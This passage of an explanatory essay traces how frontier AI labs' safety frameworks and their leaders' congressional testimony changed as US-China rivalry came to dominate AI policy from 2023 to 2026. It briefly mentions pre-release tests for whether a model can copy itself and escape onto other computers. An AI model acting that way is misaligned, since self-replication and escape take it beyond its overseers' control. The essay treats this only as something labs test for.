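# How Competition Between Nations Changed the Reasons AI Labs Give for Their Safety Policies

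## What did the labs first promise, and what reasons did they give?

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for detecting and managing severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, voluntarily published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, voluntarily followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, as did Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

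The companies have since replaced these texts. OpenAI published a second edition of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, Anthropic (2026) issued version 3.0 of its RSP in February 2026, and Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework in September 2025 and reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Over the same years, rivalry between the United States and China came to dominate AI policy. To judge whether that rivalry influenced these revisions, readers need to know what each company first said would make it stop and what reasons it gave for the promise.

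### If-then commitments and usage policies

The core of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called the capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Suppose a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then release the model only in a form that reliably keeps even a determined user from getting that advice. It must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous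 requests. Until the developer can do both, it should not release the model or even keep it.

The promise appeals partly because people can sign it even if they disagree about when, or whether, such a model will arrive. Those who expect one soon get real safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect the promise to require little more than some testing.

A usage policy binds customers rather than the company by setting rules for what people may do with a model they already have access to. In its first RSP, Anthropic (2023) promised to maintain and enforce a usage policy that would at least restrict content posing severe risks to humanity's survival or direct and severe harm to individuals. The labs' early bans on military use were also usage policy rules.

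### The White House commitments of July 2023

Before any of the three frameworks existed, several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had made promises to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight. The companies agreed, for instance, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous flaws (red-teaming), to protect unreleased weights from theft, to report what their models can and cannot do, and to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. Promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

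None of the eight commitments sets a capability threshold or commits a company to stop. The reasons given for red-teaming were successful products, public confidence and protection against "significant national security threats", which in context meant people using a model to build weapons or break into computers. The Biden administration said it wanted to "help America lead the way in responsible innovation", but it named no rival and, in the same paragraph, promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct.

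### Anthropic: a duty to pause

The idea of a written promise to stop came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states what level of AI capability its current protections can handle and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR presented this as a first step. After some readers worried that the page made RSPs look like a good substitute for regulation, METR reworded it in October 2023 to rule out that interpretation.

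METR also anticipated the objection that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rush ahead. It suggested that, as an exception, a developer might in some scenarios carry on if it judged the risk from others' scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The wording concerns developers of any nationality.

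Anthropic's version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), an idea it took from the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It defined catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would count as ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy and sustain itself.

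That threshold came with two sets of safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would strengthen its security so that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights and states could do so only at significant expense. It would then release the model only if world-class experts tried and failed to extract information from it that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse.

Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in technique. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model reached the threshold. If a test gave a warning and the security was not ready, Anthropic would pause training while staff checked whether it was a false alarm. If the warning was real, training would stay paused until the safeguards were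 in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic made this commitment unilaterally, meaning it would hold whatever rivals did, except in an emergency such as a rogue state scaling AI recklessly towards global catastrophe. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that it would measure a model's danger against a world without other companies' language models, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model would not loosen the standard. Its stated reason was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

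In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic justified the policy by citing the risk of catastrophe and compared it to the safety testing that carmakers and aircraft makers do before selling a product. It also hoped that if other leading labs adopted similar rules, a "race to the top" might follow, in which companies competed to solve safety problems because they had to solve them to keep scaling. Anthropic later listed four aims for the policy: to force itself to treat safeguards as requirements, to prompt other companies to follow, to build agreement about risks as models crossed thresholds, and to have governments ready to coordinate when models reached the hardest thresholds. Only the first two are recognisable in the 2023 announcement. The company may well have held the others at the time, but its later account is weaker evidence of what it thought in 2023 than the announcement itself.

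### OpenAI: a scorecard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. In each category OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. A model rated high for weapons, for example, could enable anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create such a threat.

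OpenAI promised to release only models that scored medium or below for risk with safeguards in place, and to develop further only those that scored high or below. Because safeguards counted towards the score, OpenAI could still sell a model with dangerous underlying abilities if refusals, or limiting access to trusted customers, lowered its score enough. The company's leadership would make the decisions, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group that could not block them, and the board could overrule the leadership. OpenAI called a pause the "last resort (but potentially necessary)". The scoring rule was as firm as anything in Anthropic's policy, but the people running the business would judge whether a safeguard had worked.

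The first reason OpenAI gave was that the scientific study of catastrophic risk from AI had "fallen far short of where we need to be". Aleksander Madry, then its head of preparedness, made the same case in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023): "We really need to have science." OpenAI also described the framework as another way to meet its White House commitments. It mentioned other companies only as contributors to the effort or as firms it encouraged to do the same.

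### Google DeepMind: a pause, or something else

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* names Critical Capability Levels in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. One such level is the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. The compute interval was fourfold at Anthropic and a little over twofold at OpenAI.

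Google DeepMind's framework imposed a looser obligation than the other two. If a model tripped a warning before safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". Its example of an additional protocol was a more precise test, which a company can run without pausing development or deployment. Its stated goal was still that no model would reach a critical level without appropriate security. But it published a list of safeguards without yet deciding which were appropriate to each level, a gap that Karnofsky pointed out in his comparison for the Carnegie Endowment. The company called the framework exploratory and hoped to have it running by early 2025.

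Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that future breakthroughs might bring risks beyond those of present models, and tied the policy to Google's existing AI Principles. They acknowledged that strong safeguards might slow innovation and make the technology less widely accessible, and said they wanted to strike a balance. The wish for balance has nothing to do with China, but it could justify a weaker safeguard just as easily as a race between nations could.

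### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, sixteen companies signed a common set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and define the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. If no safeguard could keep the risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model "at all". This language was stronger than Google DeepMind's, though each company would set its own thresholds, with input from its home government where appropriate. The signatories also promised to publish any changes to their approach and their reasons for them.

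The text itself gives few reasons beyond "safe and trustworthy AI". Fuller statements appear in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, argued that no single country or company could ensure AI safety alone. OpenAI's Anna Makanju spoke of spreading safety practices and refining them alongside the science, and Anthropic's Michael Sellitto spoke of responsible development. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer, also signed, and the British government presented this as an achievement.

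The labs' first frameworks mostly describe foreign states as thieves or attackers. Anthropic wanted to make its weights expensive for a state to steal, and OpenAI mentioned Russian disinformation groups among those a model might help. A state appears as a competitor in building AI only in Anthropic's emergency exception. But competition between companies was a worry from the start, and METR and Anthropic both wrote rules with it in mind.

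### How to compare a promise with its replacement

A new version of a commitment can change the wording, the obligation (what the company must do), the trigger (the circumstances in which it must act) or the stated rationale (the reason the company gives in public). Each row below changes one of these in this invented clause: "We will not release a model that can coach a novice in making a biological weapon until its safeguards pass outside testing, because misuse could kill thousands."

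| What changes | The clause afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wording | "We will withhold any model able to guide a beginner in making a biological weapon until its safeguards pass outside testing, because misuse could kill thousands." |
| Reason | "We will not release a model that can coach a novice in making a biological weapon until its safeguards pass outside testing, because a rival state could turn it against us." |
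| Obligation | "We will publish a risk assessment before we release a model that can coach a novice in making a biological weapon, because misuse could kill thousands." |
| Trigger | "Unless a competitor has already released one, we will not release a model that can coach a novice in making a biological weapon until its safeguards pass outside testing, because misuse could kill thousands." |

Changing the reason sounds the most dramatic, but it leaves the company's obligations exactly as they were. A change to the obligation is easier to miss because the new clause describes the same risk of death but no longer requires the company to withhold anything. The altered trigger is an example of a competitor clause, a passage that makes a company's safety obligations depend on what other developers do.

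Where a text mentions a rival, it also matters whether that rival is a company or a country. Commercial competition is rivalry for customers, staff and investment, whatever the firms' nationality. National-competition rhetoric is the argument that a policy is needed because one's country, or democracies, must stay ahead of a rival state. A rough test is whether the passage would still make sense if the rival were a domestic company. Anthropic's footnote about the "race to the bottom" would, but its exception for a rogue state would not. Zhipu.ai is a harder case because it is both a commercial competitor and a Chinese company, so the answer depends on which of those facts a lab appeals to. A lab that writes only of "other developers" has appealed to neither, and the phrase should not be read as a reference to China.

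## How did rivalry with China become a standard argument in AI policy?

Warnings about describing AI as a race predate the first safety framework by more than five years. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) noted that this description was becoming more common, both in military contexts and more broadly. The paper attributed this partly to real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But it warned that talk of a race, like a real race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. It called on researchers to look for other ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation.

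Talk of an AI race between nations was easy to find by the late 2010s. Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China had set 2030 as its date for global leadership, as CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) recounts. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg provided an early example of using rivalry with China to argue against regulation. In notes prepared for a Senate hearing in April 2018, he called US technology companies a key asset for the country and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese firms. The law professor Gilad Abiri cites the notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a history and critique of the claim that countries must give up AI regulation to win the race.

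### The chip controls of October 2022

The US government first used the rivalry to justify holding China back, rather than to justify freeing American companies from rules. On 7 October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export to China certain advanced chips, items for its supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced chips. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China used such chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. One official, Thea Kendler, added that China sought to be a world leader in AI by 2030 and was using these capabilities to watch its own citizens.

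The rules reflected a broader aim that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set out in September. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The bureau repeated the phrase when it briefed the public on the controls, according to *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), a note to clients from the law firm Arnold & Porter.

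None of this addressed how American labs should test or release their models. A bigger lead could give them more time to be careful. When Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched a plan for American AI legislation in June 2023, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead" and set the rules for the technology. Until 2024, the best-known official uses of the argument supported restrictions on China or American rules for AI.

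The public record may understate how much the rivalry mattered to the Biden administration. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios report on what Biden officials said in private. According to that report, they worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but judged every move by whether it would keep China from reaching advanced AI first.

### Three essays from 2024

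Between June and October 2024, a former lab employee and two chief executives each published a piece arguing that democracies should stay ahead in AI. They asked for different things, though people often cite the three together.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. On 4 June he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay predicting that AI could match people at most knowledge work as soon as 2027. He expected superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, to follow and give the country that had it "a decisive economic and military advantage". In a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that the free world's survival was at stake.

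Aschenbrenner accused the labs of treating security as an afterthought. He predicted that they would leak crucial breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a claim that Axios highlighted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He wanted strict secrecy and expected the government to eventually run the work as a national defence project. He also argued that a lead would help with safety, because a country could use part of a two-year lead to make its systems controllable, but a two-month lead would be too short. Lawfare, which covers national security law, pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same forecast.

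Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published his op-ed in the *Washington Post* on 25 July. He asked whether the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or whether authoritarian governments would, in words that Losey (2024), in *The Future of AI*, quotes, "use AI to cement and expand their power". The op-ed contained four requests:

- security measures, developed with the government, to protect the coalition's lead;
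- public-private partnerships to build data centres and power supplies;
- a "commercial diplomacy" policy, covering export controls and foreign investment;
- new international bodies to set norms, with safety as a particular focus.

In an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), Altman complained that Washington was not taking the race seriously enough, though he did not ask the government to take over the labs. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024) agreed with him about cybersecurity and export controls but called for Congress to act more decisively on safety. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* said there was an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

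In October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about the good AI could do in medicine and economic development. He argued that AI does not inherently favour democracy, so democracies would have to work to make it do so. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply chain, scale up AI quickly and deny adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority while offering to share AI's benefits with countries that backed it, until its remaining opponents found it better to join than to compete.

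The proposals differ mainly in whom they would burden. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the labs would have lost much of their independence. Altman's would have brought them public help with infrastructure that OpenAI needed anyway. Amodei's relied on denying chips to China, which would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A company can believe in a policy it gains from, so these benefits don't establish anyone's motive, but they are a reason not to assume that the stated rationale is the whole explanation.

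None of the three proposed dropping a lab's safety framework. Amodei's call to scale quickly is still in tension with Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. He could reply that a coalition with a long lead has time to pause, as Aschenbrenner had argued, but that works only if the lead is real and the coalition is willing to use it that way.

### DeepSeek and the speech in Paris

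President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on the day he took office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed his own order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for a plan to achieve it. The White House described Biden's requirements as onerous and a threat to American technological leadership.

Also on 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics and coding, and anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had also reported spending under $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on, a figure that left out earlier research and the cost of buying chips. On 27 January Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Trump had signed his order by then,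 so the panic over DeepSeek could not have prompted it, but it did make the order's premise easier to argue for.

R1 mattered to the argument because it made the American lead look short. Abiri cites measurements showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Amodei argued within days that DeepSeek's progress made chip controls more important, because China's access to chips would decide whether it could match far larger American training runs. But *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted to the controls with models that needed less computing power, which suggests that the controls also gave them a reason to use their chips more efficiently.

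On 11 February Vice President J. D. Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish their safety frameworks by this summit. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He also accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda, and cautioned allies against partnering with them, apparently with China in mind. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration.

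Vance had combined two claims that people had often made separately. One was that a hostile state might misuse AI, which was also the reasoning behind the 2022 chip controls. The other was that safety rules at home would slow American companies down. The first claim doesn't imply the second, since a government can deny chips to China and still require its own labs to test their models. Senator Ted Cruz connected them more bluntly in May, when he announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

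### Two institutes get new names

Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said the institute, which tests advanced models for the government, would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. These reasons would apply equally if China had no AI industry.

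The American change came in June 2025, had a different justification, and was the only one to make rivalry between countries part of the institute's job. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new centre would still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess adversaries' AI systems, follow the state of international competition and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

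### From "Winning the Race" to mid-2026

The plan Trump had ordered appeared in July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. It opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. On that basis, it calls for faster permits for data centres and fewer federal rules, and recommends that agencies consider a state's AI regulations when awarding AI-related funds.

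The same plan also calls for more research into how models work and how to control them, government testing of frontier models for national security risks, better enforcement of chip controls, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. So although the plan is named after the race, it treats some safety work as part of winning. The plan was not binding by itself, but IAPP's *AI in every home* explains that the three executive orders that came with it do bind federal agencies. One of those orders promotes exports of American AI technology.

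By this time, concern about China was almost universal in Washington's AI debate. Just Security reviewed some of the submissions sent to the White House for the plan and found this concern in nearly all of them. But arguments based on it did not always succeed. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

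Trump returned to the issue on 11 December 2025 with an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order describes a race with adversaries and states that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Yet in the same week he agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips, far better than those it could previously export to China, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Lutnick had defended an earlier sale by saying that he wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. The US government was now justifying the sale of advanced chips by the same aim of staying ahead that it had used to justify withholding them in 2022.

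By June 2026 the administration had also set up a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine the labs' most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that opposes government review of models before release, saw the scheme as a sign that the labs, the security agencies and competition with China were becoming more closely linked.

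Chinese leaders have their own version of the argument. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Abiri believes the same thinking helped soften China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from those rules but kept security assessments and content controls. He admits the evidence is circumstantial, because the Chinese government deliberates in secret. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject of his earlier warning in 2025. He thought the stronger forms of the race story came almost exclusively from the West and that many of its promoters stood to gain.

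### Has anyone measured the change?

The speeches and plans show that powerful people used the argument, but they don't show how much more often companies and governments used it after 2023. Several research teams have counted or categorized language about an AI race, but none of them has answered that question.

The largest count of such language comes from *Contending Frames* (2021), for which Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million news articles published by 325 American sources between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI. In these they counted 1,702 uses of a "competition" frame, identified by words such as "arms race" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. That was more than for any of the three other frames they tested, such as killer robots or lost jobs. But the competition frame appeared in only 1.3 per cent of AI articles in 2020,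 and its share had peaked in 2015. The count also includes rivalry between companies as well as between countries, and articles using the frame mentioned Google more than any other organisation.

An earlier study from the same centre, CSET's *Mainframes*, more usefully examined whether writers in some 4,000 articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* used the frame to explain events, urge a change or criticise the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose, though the share of articles urging change or criticising the frame was growing. The data in both studies end before ChatGPT's release.

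Two later studies look more directly at how the industry talks about AI. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words from politicians, companies, campaigners and others in the EU, Britain and the United States, and found that industry speakers described AI as a journey and a race more consistently than the other groups did. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, coded 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. She describes how participants, most of them from the technology industry, made some forms of regulation seem infeasible or even anti-American. Her method is interpretive and was not meant to measure how often this happened.

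The biggest collection of company and public texts is the set of 10,068 comments on the Action Plan. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to assign each comment up to two of six "worldviews". They discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, which left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else. In a trial, Gemini's worldview labels matched a second model's about 85 per cent of the time.

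Their labels cannot be used to count race language, however. The instructions list "compete with China" as a typical phrase of an "Accelerationist" and "global technology race" as typical of a "National Security Hawk", so the same argument could get either label. The researchers also treat Anthropic as both a safety advocate and a national security hawk, because its submission called for mandatory testing and strict export controls. A count of hawks would therefore group it with companies that wanted fewer rules.

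*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen et al., 2026) sorted comments from the same consultation by topic and concluded that the finished plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. This is some evidence that the government shared the private sector's priorities. But two texts can cover the same topic without making the same argument, and similarity between them doesn't show that one influenced the other.

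An adequate count of race language would compare the same kinds of text from the same companies each year from 2023, and report its frequency per thousand words. Coders would have to record whether the rival was a company or a country, and whether the writer wanted looser rules, stricter rules, public money or limits on exports. Two people would need to code a sample independently to show that the categories were reliable. The 2025 comments could supply one year of data, and the more than 1,400 comments on the Commerce Department's 2023 consultation on AI accountability could supply another. Some of the difference between the two sets would come from the questions, because the 2023 consultation asked how to make AI systems trustworthy, while the 2025 request followed an order about "American leadership".

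## What did lab leaders tell the US government before and after?

Sam Altman testified to the Senate about AI in May 2023 and again in May 2025. Because he was running OpenAI both times and faced some of the same questions, the two transcripts allow a closer comparison than any count of race language. In 2023 he asked Congress to license powerful models, but in 2025 he told a senator that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be "disastrous".

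### Altman in May 2023

Altman raised licensing in his opening statement, before any senator had asked about it. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he suggested that the government combine licences with testing for models above a certain level of ability. Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman gave three:

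- a new agency that could grant licences and take them away;
- safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers;
- audits by independent experts to check that the model had met the standards.

He also agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which models his proposed law would cover. Altman replied that a threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easiest, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as change people's beliefs or behaviour or help create new biological agents. Seven months later, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework covered both persuasion and biological weapons, so the company's voluntary policy took much the same approach as the law he had proposed.

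Altman's stated reason for licensing was the danger of future systems. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, did not need a licensing agency. He said one would be needed as companies approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI uses to mean AI that can handle complex problems at a human level in many fields.

Altman himself named China only once during the hearing. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman answered that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He still supported the agency and treated this as a risk to manage. He also wanted the United States to lead in setting international standards, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and American influence over the chip supply chain as leverage.

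The senators emphasized foreign rivals more than Altman did. When Josh Hawley asked about a proposed six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Altman objected that safety standards mattered more than a calendar date. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, argued that adversaries were moving ahead and the world would not wait.

A leading lab could favour licensing to keep out competitors as well as to reduce danger. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside Altman, warned that rules could shut out small companies because only large ones could afford to comply. Altman had just raised the same concern and said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. His statement is evidence against that motive, but not conclusive, because an established company can still benefit when newcomers need a licence to catch up.

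### Altman in May 2025

At the second hearing (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025), Altman asked mainly for power stations, data centres, chip factories and skilled immigrants. He told Senator Cynthia Lummis that he wanted one "light touch" federal framework, because complying with 50 sets of state rules would slow companies down. Fortune (2025) described his testimony as very different from his earlier appearance, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw a notable shift among several industry leaders.

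Altman still supported some rules. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He thought some policy was good but had grown more afraid that it would go too far as he "learned more about how the world works". He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should concentrate on the riskiest uses. He also called outside testing a critical part of OpenAI's process, although Senator John Hickenlooper had asked about voluntary evaluations.

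Altman had also become wary of official standards. When asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set AI standards, the other three witnesses, from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft, said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it", but added that it could help. He wanted the industry to work out its own standards before the government adopted them.

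Altman (2025) wrote in his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, that an American-led AI built on democratic values must prevail over an authoritarian one. He had already said in 2023 that AI needed democratic values and that American leadership was therefore critical. But he had then used that claim to argue for a licensing agency and international standards, whereas in 2025 he used it to argue for infrastructure and light rules.

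He was also less alarmed about China than many of the senators. He thought American models were the best, though not by "a huge amount of time", and called DeepSeek's breakthrough "not a huge deal". Most of his answers did not mention China. When he explained why prior approval would be so harmful, he said people would turn to a better product from "somebody else" whose work was not similarly delayed.

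That "somebody else" almost has to be foreign. A federal licensing law would bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike, so none of them could overtake the others by avoiding it. Competition from abroad is therefore a much stronger argument against a federal rule than commercial competition at home. This may be part of why the national argument is so useful to companies that want fewer federal rules, whether or not they believe it.

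Altman's change of position is hardest to reconcile with his own forecast. In 2023 he argued for licensing because AGI was approaching. In 2025 he told the committee that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which by his earlier reasoning made a licensing agency more urgent. He could reply that two years of releasing models had taught OpenAI how to make them safe, and he did say he was proud of its safety record. But he had never based his argument for licensing on the models of 2023, so a good safety record with those models would not refute it.

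### What OpenAI put in writing

After the second hearing, senators sent Altman written questions. Schatz asked whether OpenAI still maintained the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit, and the company answered that it "remains committed to fulfilling" them. When he asked the same about its promises to the Biden White House, OpenAI replied only that it continued to prioritise safe, secure and transparent AI. It did not withdraw those promises, but it did not confirm them either, and it did not explain why its two answers differed.

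Elsewhere in the written answers, OpenAI used competition with China to argue for a more active government. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked how NIST could help American competitiveness, OpenAI replied that China had backed its companies in the bodies that set standards for 5G mobile networks, and warned that something similar was happening in AI. It suggested that NIST help American companies take part in setting standards, develop better ways of measuring what models can do, and align different countries' risk frameworks. It also supported continued voluntary testing with the US AI Safety Institute, which the administration renamed weeks later.

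### Did the hearings decide the answers?

One objection to comparing these two hearings is that the committees chose different subjects. The first was subtitled "Rules for Artificial Intelligence", and Blumenthal opened it by describing a series of hearings meant to write those rules. The second was called "Winning the AI Race", and Senator Ted Cruz opened it by saying that America had to beat China. Witnesses who want to be helpful will fit their testimony to the subject of the hearing.

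The wording of questions also mattered. Altman called prior approval disastrous after Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union in adopting a "heavy handed" version of it. In 2023, Altman had proposed a narrower system that would require licences for the most capable models and largely spare smaller companies and open-source developers. Someone could support that proposal and still dislike what Cruz described.

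The points Altman raised himself are better evidence than those he agreed to. He brought up licensing himself in 2023. In his prepared statement in 2025, written before he heard any questions, he mentioned safety testing and "common-sense restrictions to prevent harm" but not licensing. Senator Dan Sullivan then openly invited him to list what he needed from the government. The question was about keeping America's lead, so it leaned towards help for industry, but Altman chose to include a light regulatory framework in his answer. He left out the licensing agency, which had come first on the list he gave Kennedy.

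A witness could also raise government review at a hearing about winning. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the same committee that the federal government should lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews", although he had earlier warned against preapproval requirements, especially from states.

The theme probably explains much of the difference in tone and some of the difference in emphasis, but it does not explain why Altman dropped his main proposal. His own explanation, which he gave to Schatz, was that he had come to fear regulation going too far. The politics had also changed. Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anyone, even on his side of the committee, was proposing European-style preapproval. Few senators in 2025 would have been ready to create a licensing agency if a company had asked for one.

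### Anthropic in July 2023 and June 2025

Dario Amodei testified before Blumenthal's subcommittee two months after Altman's first hearing. In his written testimony, he went further than the White House commitments Anthropic had signed a few days earlier. He wanted the law to require new models to pass rigorous safety tests before release, including tests by outside parties and government experts. He compared this to the rules for cars and aircraft. His main example of the danger was biological weapons, which he thought AI could help many more people make within two or three years.

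Anthropic was already combining an appeal to national advantage with a request for binding tests, while Altman was treating China mostly as a complication. Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on companies' servers, so that America could keep its lead and keep the technology away from bad actors. He also asked for more NIST funding because the science of testing AI was so young.

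Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who ran its policy work, testified in June 2025 to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. That committee exists to examine competition with China, so its theme is even harder to separate from the testimony than Cruz's was. Clark argued that AI built in democracies would serve people better than AI built under authoritarian governments. He called for stronger export controls and for federal testing of models for national security risks. He said America had to win the race but also had to get safety right.

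Clark emphasised China far more than Amodei had, as one would expect given his audience. The two main requests, chip controls and testing, were recognisably the same. Anthropic's stated reasons changed less than OpenAI's because it had made the national argument from the beginning and had used it to support safety testing rather than limit it. Continuing to ask for chip controls also cost Anthropic little directly, since it sells access to models, not chips.

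### One rivalry, several requests

The submissions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for Trump's AI Action Plan make a fairer comparison than the hearings, because all three companies were answering the same government request in March 2025. All three argued that America's lead in AI was valuable and could be lost, and asked for more electricity for data centres, but they disagreed about much of the rest.

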